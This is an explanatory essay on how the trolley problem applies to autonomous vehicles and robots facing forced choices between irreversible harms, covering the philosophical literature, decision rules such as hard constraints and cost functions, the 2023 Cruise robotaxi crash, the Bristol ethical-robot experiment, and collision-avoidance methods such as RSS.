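# The trolley problem for autonomous robots that must choose between irreversible harms

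## What is a forced choice between irreversible harms?

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may cause one death to prevent several others. Philosophers devised it for human agents, such as a tram driver or a surgeon. Writers on robotics have since applied it to machines that move among people and select their own actions, especially automated vehicles, which perform the whole driving task themselves, at least under set conditions. Such a machine faces a forced choice when every option, including inaction, harms someone or leaves someone at serious risk. For example, a car faces a forced choice when it can no longer stop and there is a person ahead and a wall on either side.

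The machine's action at that moment depends on work that people did long before. *Social Impact*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, observes that agents sometimes have only bad options, and that a designer then decides, explicitly or implicitly, what the agent will do. A designer who never considers the question still decides implicitly, because the braking and steering software will produce some movement regardless.

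### The driver, the surgeon and the bystander

The runaway tram first appeared in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, a 1967 paper by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Its driver can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless the court finds a culprit for some crime. The real culprit is unknown, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each case trades one life for five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

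Hallvard Lillehammer notes in *The Trolley Problem*, an essay collection he edited, that people sometimes use the name for the driver's story alone. In the academic literature, he writes, the problem proper arises when two cases end in the same harms but most people still judge them differently.

Catholic moral theology offers an explanation in the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at it. The driver does not need the lone workman to die and would be glad if he escaped, whereas the judge's plan requires a death. Foot had once found this reasoning conclusive, but she came to think it drew the line in the wrong place. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would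 be purely a side effect, yet it still seems wrong for the hospital to make the gas.

Foot's own explanation distinguishes negative duties, which are obligations not to injure people, for instance by killing or robbing them, from positive duties, which are obligations to help them. The driver has a negative duty not to kill the five and another not to kill the one. Since he cannot keep both, he should do the least injury he can. The judge has a negative duty and a positive one, because he can help the hostages only by inflicting an injury himself, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter. The same distinction separates two medical cases. Doctors who withhold a scarce drug from one patient because five others could each live on a fifth of the dose are choosing whom to help, whereas doctors who kill a man for his body parts injure one person to help others. Foot did not claim that the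 negative duty always outweighs the positive one, however many people could be helped.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, turned the medical case into the standard contrast. A surgeon could save five dying patients by transplanting organs from a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up, but the man refuses to give them up. Everyone she asked said that the surgeon may not operate but that the trolley driver may turn. Foot's explanation, in Thomson's wording, is that killing one is worse than letting five die, which is all the surgeon does if he doesn't operate. The driver would kill five by doing nothing, since he is driving the trolley into them, and killing five is worse than killing one.

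Thomson then changed the case so that the driver has fainted and a bystander is standing next to a switch that would send the trolley onto the side track. The bystander can throw the switch and kill one person, or leave it alone and let five die. The surgeon has the same alternatives, yet Thomson judged that the bystander may throw the switch. If she was right, the difference between killing and letting die cannot by itself explain why the surgeon must not kill the young man.

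She next considered whether saving the five requires the victim. If the young man had vanished just before the operation, the surgeon could have saved no one, whereas the bystander could still have saved the five if the side track had been empty. But she found this test too simple as well. If the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the lone man's body stops the trolley, the bystander needs his victim just as the surgeon does. She thought it would still be permissible for him to turn the trolley.

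Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Thomson changed her mind in 2008 and argued that someone who would not turn the trolley onto himself is not entitled to turn it onto a stranger. William FitzPatrick replied that morality cannot demand such an extreme self-sacrifice, and that the reasons for limiting the deaths remain. A variant by Frances Kamm, with five people on each track, seems harder for critics of the distinction between doing and allowing harm to answer. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, the bystander should be indifferent between turning the trolley and leaving it, but plainly he must leave it. So the distinction probably matters, even if a large enough difference in numbers can outweigh it.

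An automated car is usually in the driver's position, because it drives into whatever it hits, even when it only holds its course. It can also be in the bystander's position. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, the philosopher Geoff Keeling (2019) describes a motorcyclist skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist slides into the pedestrians and they die. If it accelerates into him, he dies and they are unharmed. Accelerating leads to fewer deaths, but Keeling thinks the car may permissibly brake, and that what matters here is whether the car does the harm or merely allows it.

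### What counts as a trolley case

A forced choice can be messy, with dozens of possible manoeuvres and no certainty about where any of them leads. A trolley case is the simplified kind. Keeling gives it four features:

1. The vehicle must choose one of two actions.
2. It knows what the consequences of each action will be.
3. Each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two affected parties.
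4. The interests of those parties cannot all be satisfied.

In an example from the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, a car can either continue and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) reports a different list by Barbara Fried, a critic of trolley problems in general. In her list, the agent is an individual and not an institution, the decision is a one-off, the causal chain from decision to outcome is short, the consequences are certain beforehand, and there is no opportunity to extend the reasoning to more cases or more varied ones. Both lists include certainty. But a single robot crash could meet all four of Keeling's conditions while the decision behind it fails several of Fried's, because a manufacturer that installs one program in a whole fleet is an institution setting a policy for many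 occasions. Whether cases this simplified are relevant to real robots at all is disputed.

### Whose interests are in conflict

A balance-of-interest dilemma is a forced choice to be settled by weighing the conflicting interests of the people affected. Not every grim choice is one. Foot retells the story of a party of potholers whose fat companion is stuck in the mouth of a cave while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite, which would kill him but let them escape. If his head is inside the cave, he will drown with them if they don't use it, and Foot sees no serious conflict of interests because he dies either way and the dynamite saves the others. If his head is outside, rescuers will eventually free him, so his interests conflict with theirs. Similarly, if a person will die whichever option a robot chooses, that death gives it no reason to prefer one option over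 another.

The remaining dilemmas differ in the kinds of harm the robot must choose between. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz describes a self-driving car on a busy street when a boy runs out after his ball. Braking alone will not save him, so the car prepares to veer into a parked car. If the parked car is empty, the choice is between the boy's life and property, and few people would hesitate. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) accepted damage to property in preference to personal injury, according to a summary published by iMOVE, an Australian transport research body. The difficulty is perception, because the self-driving car has to establish that nobody is in the parked one.

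Scheutz then puts a person in the parked car, so the choice is between one life and another and can't be settled by counting. The two people may still differ in who they are, how likely each is to die, and how each came to be in danger. The German rules exclude choosing by who they are, at least by personal features such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution.

Foot thought it obvious that an agent who must injure either one person or several should injure the one. She said much the same about helping people, but Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed with her on that point in a reply printed directly after Foot's essay. Anscombe argued that if a doctor gives all of a scarce drug to one patient instead of five others, none of the five can complain that the doctor wronged him, because none was owed the drug and it did not go to waste. She accepted that "they are more" is a perfectly good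 reason for helping the larger group, but denied that a rescuer acts badly by not making it his reason. All her examples concern help, so her argument applies much more directly to a robot that rescues people than to one that is about to run somebody over.

### Why irreversibility matters

An irreversible harm, such as death or permanent injury, is one that no later action can undo. Most mistakes by machines can be undone. If a warehouse robot drops a box, it can pick the box up again, or its owner can replace the contents. The usual responses to error are retrying, repairing, compensating and asking for advice, and all of them depend on someone still being able to correct the error later.

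In the story of the lethal fumes, Foot remarks that the dead patient's relatives would presumably win a lawsuit against the hospital. The compensation would go to them, not to him. A robot can ask for advice only if it has a working connection and enough time. Scheutz describes a care robot whose patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication, which the robot may give only after consulting a remote supervisor. The wireless link is down. The patient suffers while the robot keeps calling, but can still be treated when the link comes back. The car facing the boy has no time to consult anyone. Gathering information can also do harm. In another of Scheutz's examples, a military transport vehicle carrying wounded soldiers would put them at risk by making a detour to find out how strong the enemy is.

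The severity of a harm is separate from its timing. Thomson notes that some killings take time to cause death, and the agent could still intervene during that time. For example, someone who has given a slow poison can fetch the antidote. In a collision, the last chance to correct the error normally passes before the impact.

Waiting is therefore valuable when one option is irreversible and the other is not. Foot mentions the sailors Dudley and Stephens, who were adrift without food, killed and ate the cabin boy, and were rescued not long afterwards. They had acted as if they were certain of their fate, though they were not. A forced choice between irreversible harms is so hard because waiting does not postpone the choice either. It amounts to taking one of the options, and somebody may die as a result.

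### How a robot's choice is described

A decision rule is the procedure a robot uses to choose among its available actions. Scheutz writes the simplest kind as "in S do A", for example, braking if something blocks the lane. A hard constraint forbids an action whatever its benefits, as in "never drive onto the pavement". In Scheutz's version, the robot checks a stored set of impermissible actions before it moves.

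A cost function gives each action a number, such as 1 for denting a door and 1,000 for injuring a pedestrian, so that the robot can take the action with the lowest number. Philosophers often use a utility function instead, in which higher numbers are better and the agent picks the action with the highest expected value.

Expected harm is the severity of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over everyone affected. For an action *a*:

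H(*a*) = Σ (probability of each harm to each person, given *a*) × (severity of that harm)

Invented figures can illustrate expected harm in the earlier case of the boy and the occupied parked car. A death counts as 100 and a broken arm as 5. If staying in lane and braking carries a 60% chance of killing the boy, its expected harm is 60. If veering carries a 10% chance of killing the person in the parked car and a 40% chance of breaking the passenger's arm, its expected harm is 10 + 2 = 12. A robot that minimizes expected harm veers.

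Someone had to supply the numbers 100 and 5. The sum also leaves out that the person in the parked car was in no danger until the robot turned the wheel. Foot thought it might well matter whether a victim was uninvolved in the threatened disaster. A designer could include such facts because, as Keeling points out, a utility function can assign values to outcomes that include whether a person was killed or allowed to die.

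### Three robots with no harmless option

The best-known case for a car is the tunnel problem. In The Conversation's *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life*, a car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs across, trips, and lies in the middle of the lane. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the entrance and kill its passenger. This choice between one life and another meets all four of Keeling's conditions for a trolley case, with the further difficulty that the passenger is the car's own user. In a less clear-cut example, which Keeling takes from earlier work, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can brake and collide with the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. In practice, it would have to choose based only on probabilities.

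A rescue robot that has time to reach only one of two people in danger is in a different moral position, because it has not threatened anyone. Someone may die whichever way it goes, but it would be failing to help that person rather than running him over. The conflict is therefore between two positive duties, and Anscombe's doubts about numbers apply. Scheutz's military transport vehicle is a harder case. Missing soldiers call it from behind enemy lines while the wounded on board need medical attention. Driving back endangers people already in its care, and driving on may leave the callers to die.

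An unmanned aircraft that has lost power must come down somewhere. Foot described a similar choice for a human pilot, who is deciding whether to steer a crashing plane from a more to a less inhabited area, then replaced him with the tram driver to make the parallel with the judge closer. With no pilot or passengers on board, only people on the ground are at risk. If the aircraft cannot detect them individually, as may happen, its choice between more and less populated areas is a choice between levels of expected harm, with no identified victim in either area. Unlike a car, it cannot stop while it works out which area has the lower expected harm.

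## Why do common robot decision rules fail when every option does harm?

Engineers commonly try to keep a robot from hurting people by forbidding dangerous actions, making it stop when something goes wrong, having it call a human, or making it avoid irreversible steps. These rules all need at least one acceptable option, and there isn't one when every option does harm. A cost function works better in this situation because some action always has the lowest number. But its designer has to put numbers on harms that people disagree about, and the action it selects can change from one moment to the next.

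### Hard constraints can rule out every action

Suppose a rule forbids an automated car from taking any action with more than a 1% risk of killing someone. The rule works well in ordinary traffic, because the car can discard a few dangerous manoeuvres and choose from the many that remain. Then a lorry sheds its load just ahead. The car's software estimates a 20% risk of a death if the car brakes in its lane, 25% if it swerves left and 30% if it swerves right. All three exceed 1%, so the rule permits none of them.

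If the software finds no permitted action, the car will still do something. What it does depends on how the software handles that case, and perhaps nobody thought about a lorry's load when designing it. The software might repeat the last command, which was to keep driving. It might instead release the controls or run a routine written for a broken sensor. The result won't necessarily be the 20% option, and driving on could be worse than all three.

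The constraint only separates permitted actions from forbidden ones, so it can't distinguish a 20% risk of death from a 30% risk when both exceed the limit. Raising the limit to 22% would let the car brake in this case, but it would also permit a 22% risk of death on a quiet street where a safe option was available.

*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016), describes the same failure in terms of control theory. A dilemma is an "infeasible" problem, meaning that no combination of steering, braking and acceleration satisfies all the constraints. Each added constraint makes such a conflict more likely. Most conflicts are much milder than a trolley case. For example, a car may have to cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash.

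Their remedy is the soft constraint, which normally holds like any other. When no option satisfies every constraint, the software replaces it with a very large penalty for breaking it. The car then chooses the option that breaks its constraints the least. In the lorry example it would brake, since 20% exceeds the limit by the least. But the car is then using a cost function, and somebody has to decide how much worse it is to break one constraint than another.

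The best-known hard constraint for robots is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In Thomson's switch case, a robot would break this law by throwing the switch, which injures the one person on the side track, or by leaving it alone, which lets five people come to harm. The law provides no way to rank one death against five. Removing the clause on inaction would permit the robot to leave the switch alone, but it would also permit the robot to let someone walk off a cliff. The change also wouldn't help a moving car that can't avoid hitting someone, because the car injures whoever it drives into.

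Asimov's other two laws require a robot to obey orders and to protect itself, but both are subordinate to the First Law, so neither can settle a choice between harms. In *Crashing Into the Unknown*, Gurney (2016) considers the laws ineffective for programming automated vehicles and asks what an Asimovian car would do if an accident were unavoidable and someone had to be harmed.

Gerdes and Thornton rewrite the laws for cars. A car can't measure harm well, so their version refers only to collisions. The first rule is that the car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The second is that it should not hit another vehicle, and the third is that it should not hit any other object, unless doing so is the only way to follow a higher-ranked rule. Under this ranking, a car that must hit either a pedestrian or a parked car should hit the parked car. If it must hit one of two pedestrians, it breaks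 the first rule either way, and the ranking doesn't determine which one to avoid.

### Stopping is a manoeuvre with risks of its own

When an automated vehicle can't continue safely, it usually falls back to the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest available. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the industry document defining the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

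Even a perfectly executed stop can create a hazard. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car that treats both lane boundaries as hard constraints. When it meets an obstacle in its lane, it brakes to a halt and cannot continue, so the car and the obstacle together block the road for everyone behind. A rescue robot that stops abandons the person it was going to help.

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 exposed a further problem. A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing a junction alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the road beyond the junction against the signal. She had walked through the taxi's lane when oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. Koopman reconstructed the following sequence from two investigation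 reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again, with the woman underneath |
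| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the woman roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph because its software had begun pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent also found that the car failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it pulled over unnecessarily. A camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet if a spinning wheel had not triggered a different fallback.

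The taxi could have avoided dragging her by staying where it was, and Koopman reports that it would have missed her completely if it had begun braking when she entered its lane. Although neither harm was forced, the crash shows that a robot can't always fall back on "stop safely" as a single action. The taxi had to choose between stopping on the spot and stopping at the kerb, and the better choice depended on whether someone was underneath it.

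Koopman concludes that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be under it. This rule would have prevented the dragging, but staying still can also do harm, because a stationary car can be resting on someone. When the taxi stopped, one of its tyres was on the woman's leg, and the emergency crew asked the remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed her.

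She survived with severe injuries. An investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day (Cruise, 2024). Cruise tried to show the officials a full video but did not point out the dragging, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept them from seeing the video clearly.

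On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. Cruise then halted its robotaxi service and recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and ten other employees involved in briefing regulators left. The company also cut its workforce by 24%. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason for the shutdown. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, so the technical failings may have been worse than they appear.

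### Asking a human takes longer than the crash

The same timeline shows how little time a robot may have to consult anyone. The woman was in the taxi's lane for 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The remote staff in Arizona connected quickly, within five seconds of the impact. But at the speed the taxi was going, it would have covered about 135 feet in that time, and she was 21.5 feet away. Once connected, the staff would also have needed to watch the delayed video, understand it and give an instruction.

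A person inside the car doesn't have to wait for a remote connection, but may have been reading or asleep. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that someone busy with other things can understand the situation, decide what to do, and steer and brake correctly in time. They also ask whether it would be ethical for a car to return control to its driver when it predicts an imminent collision that could injure someone. By then the driver may have fewer options than the car had a second earlier. According to Koopman, Exponent concluded that a human driver could not have reacted fast enough to avoid the woman once she was in the taxi's lane, but that a computer could have.

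Asking for help is much more likely to work once the car has stopped. The taxi did not have to move off after a twentieth of a second, and waiting a few seconds would have given the remote staff a chance to keep it stopped. Koopman recommends such a pause after any detected collision, even if the car blocks traffic. He suggests that Cruise's design may have reflected earlier criticism of its taxis for blocking traffic.

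He also argues that a safety supervisor sitting in the taxi could have prevented the dragging and, on seeing the woman stranded in the next lane, might have slowed down before the first impact. Such a supervisor watches the road continuously rather than answering a call once the danger is acute. Even a human who is asked in time still has to decide whom to put at risk, so consulting one doesn't supply the missing principle.

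### Keeping options open cannot rank irreversible harms

Another cautious rule is to avoid whatever cannot be undone. It works well as long as at least one option is reversible.

The simplest version of the rule marks each action 0 if its effects are reversible and 1 if they are not, and the robot must take an action marked 0. In the tunnel problem, continuing kills the child and swerving kills the passenger, so both actions are marked 1 and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

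A designer could refine the rule by measuring how much of the future each action closes off. Killing either the child or the passenger removes everything that person might have done. Counting those possibilities is not neutral, since somebody must decide which of them matter and how much. The designer would still have to compare the two lives, although the rule seemed attractive because it avoided such comparisons.

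Using probabilities improves the rule a little. The robot could take the action with the lowest chance of any irreversible harm, which in the lorry example means braking, with a 20% chance. But this rule treats all irreversible harms as equal. Given a 20% chance of killing a pedestrian and a 25% chance of costing the passenger a fingertip, the robot would risk the pedestrian's life. Weighting each harm by its severity would correct that mistake, and the robot would then be calculating expected harm.

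Caution of this kind is most useful before a forced choice arises. A car that slows down when its view is blocked keeps more manoeuvres available, and may never reach an inevitable collision state, in which every possible manoeuvre ends in a collision. Once the car must choose between irreversible harms, no action preserves everyone's future options.

### Cost functions need exchange rates

A cost function always gives the robot an answer, because one option will have the lowest score however high the scores are. If the car in the lorry example counts a death as 100, its three options score 20, 25 and 30, and it brakes because braking scores 20.

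In that example every option risks the same kind of harm. Suppose instead that braking carries a 20% risk of killing a pedestrian, while swerving carries a 30% risk of paralysing the passenger. If the designer scores death as 100 and paralysis as 60, the expected harm is 20 for braking and 18 for swerving, so the car swerves. If the designer scores paralysis as 70, the expected harm of swerving rises to 21 and the car brakes. The risks are the same in both cases, so how the designer scores paralysis relative to death determines who is put in danger. Choosing those scores requires an ethical principle that the calculation does not provide.

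If a designer avoids naming a rate by declaring death infinitely bad, so that no amount of lesser harm could outweigh it, the car again has no way to choose. Because 20% of infinity and 30% of infinity are both infinite, all three options in the lorry example would count as equally bad.

Gerdes and Thornton note that even with finite costs, if some are orders of magnitude greater than others, the calculation can become numerically unreliable, and the car's steering and braking commands may change rapidly or become extreme. They therefore prefer to rule out collisions with a constraint rather than give them a cost a million times that of a sharp turn. Because a constraint may again leave the car with no permissible option, they soften it for such cases.

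Leaving someone out of a robot's sum of harms also sets a trade-off, because it gives harm to that person no weight. Gerdes and Thornton describe a car that gives heavy weight to protecting its occupants. Hitting a pedestrian generally injures the occupants less than hitting another vehicle does, so such a car might place little weight on avoiding pedestrians, even if nobody intended that.

Another difficulty arises when two options have nearly equal harm scores. A moving robot recalculates the scores with each new sensor reading, and each reading contains some error. A small error makes no difference when the scores are 20 and 25, but when they are 20 and 20.1, the order may reverse from one reading to the next. A robot that always follows the latest result can then change course repeatedly and use up the time it needed to carry out either option.

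### The robot that tried to save two

This happened in an experiment at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot, named A after Asimov, with a "consequence engine". This simulator predicts how each possible next action would affect the robot and anyone nearby. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and does not steer directly. Robohub describes it as a governor that inhibits actions with bad predicted results.

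In the researchers' example, a person is walking towards a hole. The robot can take four actions, and each predicted result gets a danger score from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (likely to be fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
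| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the lowest danger score for the human. Here it goes right and bumps into her, because a low-speed collision has a lower danger score than a fall. The rule resembles Asimov's First Law, but the danger scores let the robot cause a small injury to prevent a large one, which the law as written forbids. The rule treats standing still like any other action, and here standing still scores as badly as going left.

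Other robots stood in for humans in the real trials, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software. The first stand-in, H, drove straight ahead and could not detect the hole. H would turn away from anything in its path, so A could rescue H by moving in front of it. Every half second, the consequence engine simulated about 30 possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead.

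With so many actions, the researchers replaced the simple table with a formula. It gave a better score to positions near A's destination and, when a stand-in was in danger, a stronger bonus to positions near that stand-in. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the result as a weighted sum. The robot took the highest-scoring action, so the formula was in effect a cost function with the sign reversed.

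In the first trial A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second it also had to protect H, and it succeeded on every run. In the third the researchers added another stand-in, H2. Both stand-ins started the same distance from the hole and headed towards it, so that A would detect the two dangers at about the same time.

They ran this trial 33 times. Winfield reports that A saved one stand-in in 16 runs and both in three. In the other 14 runs, or about 42%, it saved neither, although it had time to save one. The videos showed A starting towards one stand-in, then turning when it detected the danger to the other. In one run that the 2014 paper illustrates, A had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds and had missed its chance to save either by 10.5 seconds, an interval long enough for nine new decisions.

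The successful runs depended partly on luck. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first, and A was already on its way when the engine detected danger to the other. In three runs, A finished the first rescue quickly enough to reach the other stand-in too.

Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, again attributes the experiment's failures to the engine running continuously, which lets A change its decision every half second. In one run he describes, A could easily have reached H2 but didn't, and both stand-ins fell in. He also writes that no ethical robots are yet in use in the real world.

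The experiment is small and artificial. A relied on an external tracking system to locate everything and on a nearby laptop to run its simulations. It also wavered because of its particular design, which kept no record of its previous decision and had no rule for breaking ties. Robots with other cost functions may not waver. Still, the repeated recalculation behind the wavering was a problem only when there were two stand-ins to save. When one was in danger, the robot performed perfectly, partly because each recalculation corrected errors in the last prediction as A approached H.

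The wavering itself is easy to cure. A could remember its first choice and keep to it. Less rigidly, it could switch only when the new option is better by more than some margin *m*:

switch from *a* to *b* only if H(*b*) + *m* < H(*a*)

With a suitable margin for expected harm, robot A would ignore tiny differences between the two rescues but could still turn round if the stand-in it was heading for changed direction and was no longer in danger. It would probably have saved one stand-in in many of the 14 failed runs.

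Winfield, Blum and Liu nevertheless called sticking to the first decision "just as bad" in their slides from the following year, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (2015). That seems wrong judged by the number saved, since one rescue is better than none. But they have a point about the reason for the choice, which would be a poor explanation to give H2's family if H2 were a person. A would save H because of a slight difference in starting time, and would then ignore H2 because it had already chosen H.

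Dennis and colleagues built a software version of the experiment that shows the problem more clearly. Their robot moved on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two simulated humans who might walk towards the hole. The first human never fell in, but the second sometimes did because of where the robot was going. The robot's first move always took it to the corner nearest its destination, and from there the hole could lie between it and the second human.

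The Bristol researchers could have added a tie-break to the original robot but chose not to, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering. Asimov had already imagined one in *The Robots of Dawn*. In a passage that a reader quoted in a comment on Winfield's account, robots compare the misery each option would cause, choose at random if the amounts are exactly equal, and then stick to the result. A random choice would save as many people as keeping to the first choice. On the grid, however, the robot would have to choose before its first move, while both humans were still within reach.

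## How far can robots be kept out of such situations?

Many engineers reply that a well-designed robot never faces a forced choice. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) describes a video interview in which David Twohig, a former director at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made this argument. He said that journalists, philosophers and thinkers discuss whether a car should save a mother and child or a group of ten, but engineers don't. In his view, an automated car must never end up in that position, because its designers build it to avoid such situations and never to react too late, as humans do. According to Caradisiac, Volvo Autonomous Solutions also disputes that trolley cases are realistic.

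The argument has several strengths. Human drivers often get into trouble by speeding, following too closely or looking away. A car that does none of these things will usually have time to stop instead of having to choose a victim. Earlier braking also helps almost everyone near the car, whereas a rule for choosing between victims protects one person by harming another. Germany's ethics commission likewise wants designers to prevent dilemmas.

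But "must never" can express a goal or a prediction. Hardly anyone objects to the goal. Whether the prediction comes true depends on how well the available methods work and on what other people do in the street.

### Staying out of inevitable collision states

The roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama analysed inevitable collision states, from which no manoeuvre avoids a crash, in a 2004 paper.

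Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second (about 22 mph) towards a wall, on a road too narrow for it to turn. Its brakes can reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second. Its shortest stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration:

10² ÷ (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres

At 10 metres per second, the car needs 6.25 metres to stop. If it is closer to the wall than that, it will crash whatever its software does. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres, so doubling the speed makes the stretch of road on which a crash is inevitable four times as long.

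A robot can plan its movements so that it stays out of these states:

1. The software proposes a short movement, perhaps half a second long.
2. It predicts where the robot and everything around it will be at the end of that movement.
3. It looks for at least one manoeuvre from there, such as an emergency stop, that hits nothing.
4. If it finds one, the robot makes the movement and stores the escape manoeuvre. If it finds none, the robot carries out the escape manoeuvre it stored last time.

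The software can't test every possible manoeuvre, but it needs to find only one that works to prove that the collision is avoidable. If it tests only a few, it will sometimes reject a safe movement, which makes the robot more cautious than necessary. A robot that starts with an escape manoeuvre will then always have one, as long as its predictions are right.

The weak point in avoiding such situations is predicting what other people will do. An oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line at any moment, so hardly any position on a two-way street is acceptable if the software must have an escape from everything other people could physically do. The software can instead assume that they will drive normally, but that assumption will occasionally be wrong.

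Avoiding collisions is also different from avoiding forced choices. In Keeling's example of the skidding motorcyclist, the car can avoid a collision by braking, but the motorcyclist then slides into the pedestrians. A rescue robot that can reach only one of two drowning people may be in no danger of hitting anything. Conversely, an empty car that will unavoidably hit one of two bollards is in an inevitable collision state, though nobody is at risk.

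### A safe distance from other people's mistakes

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, deals with prediction by specifying what a car may reasonably expect of others. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye published it in 2017. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes describes it as rules for keeping a certain distance around the car, so that there would be no collisions if everyone followed them.

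The best-known rule gives the minimum gap between a car and the vehicle ahead:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *w* is the speed of the vehicle in front, and ρ is the response time of the car behind. The formula allows for the worst case, assuming that the car behind accelerates at no more than *a* during its response time and then brakes at no less than *b*, while the vehicle in front brakes at no more than *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

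Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with a response time of half a second and *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The car behind covers 7.75 metres while responding and reaches 16 metres per second, then needs 16² ÷ 8 = 32 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 15² ÷ 16, or about 14.1 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, it would be about 51 metres. A computer's faster reactions therefore allow it to follow much more closely at the same level of safety.

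The guarantee holds only within the limits assumed in the formula. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry, it stops much more abruptly than its brakes could stop it. In the extreme case where it stops instantly, the car behind needs almost 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It has only 25.7 metres, so it will hit the wreck unless it brakes considerably harder.

Another driver can also take away an RSS car's safe distance, for example by cutting in ten metres ahead. The car must then restore that distance, and it remains too close until it does. Gerdes also points out in the Stanford HAI interview that RSS has no explicit rule for dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable, so the car's behaviour in them may result from its other rules.

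### Searching for a harmless plan

Sometimes a robot only appears to have no harmless option. In the earlier lorry example, braking hard first and then steering gently at a lower speed might have hurt nobody, but the software would never find that plan if it could choose only between braking in its lane, swerving left and swerving right.

Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*, define a moral quasi-dilemma as a situation in which every course of action the agent is immediately aware of violates some moral requirement. A course that satisfies them all may or may not exist. The agent can find out only by discovering one or by checking every possible plan, and there are generally far too many plans to check.

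In their version of the trolley problem, a person in the cab of a train with failed brakes has ten seconds before it reaches a junction, where a switch would send it towards one worker instead of five. But the cab may have other controls, and one of them might be an emergency brake. Someone who spends the ten seconds comparing one death with five won't have time to look for it.

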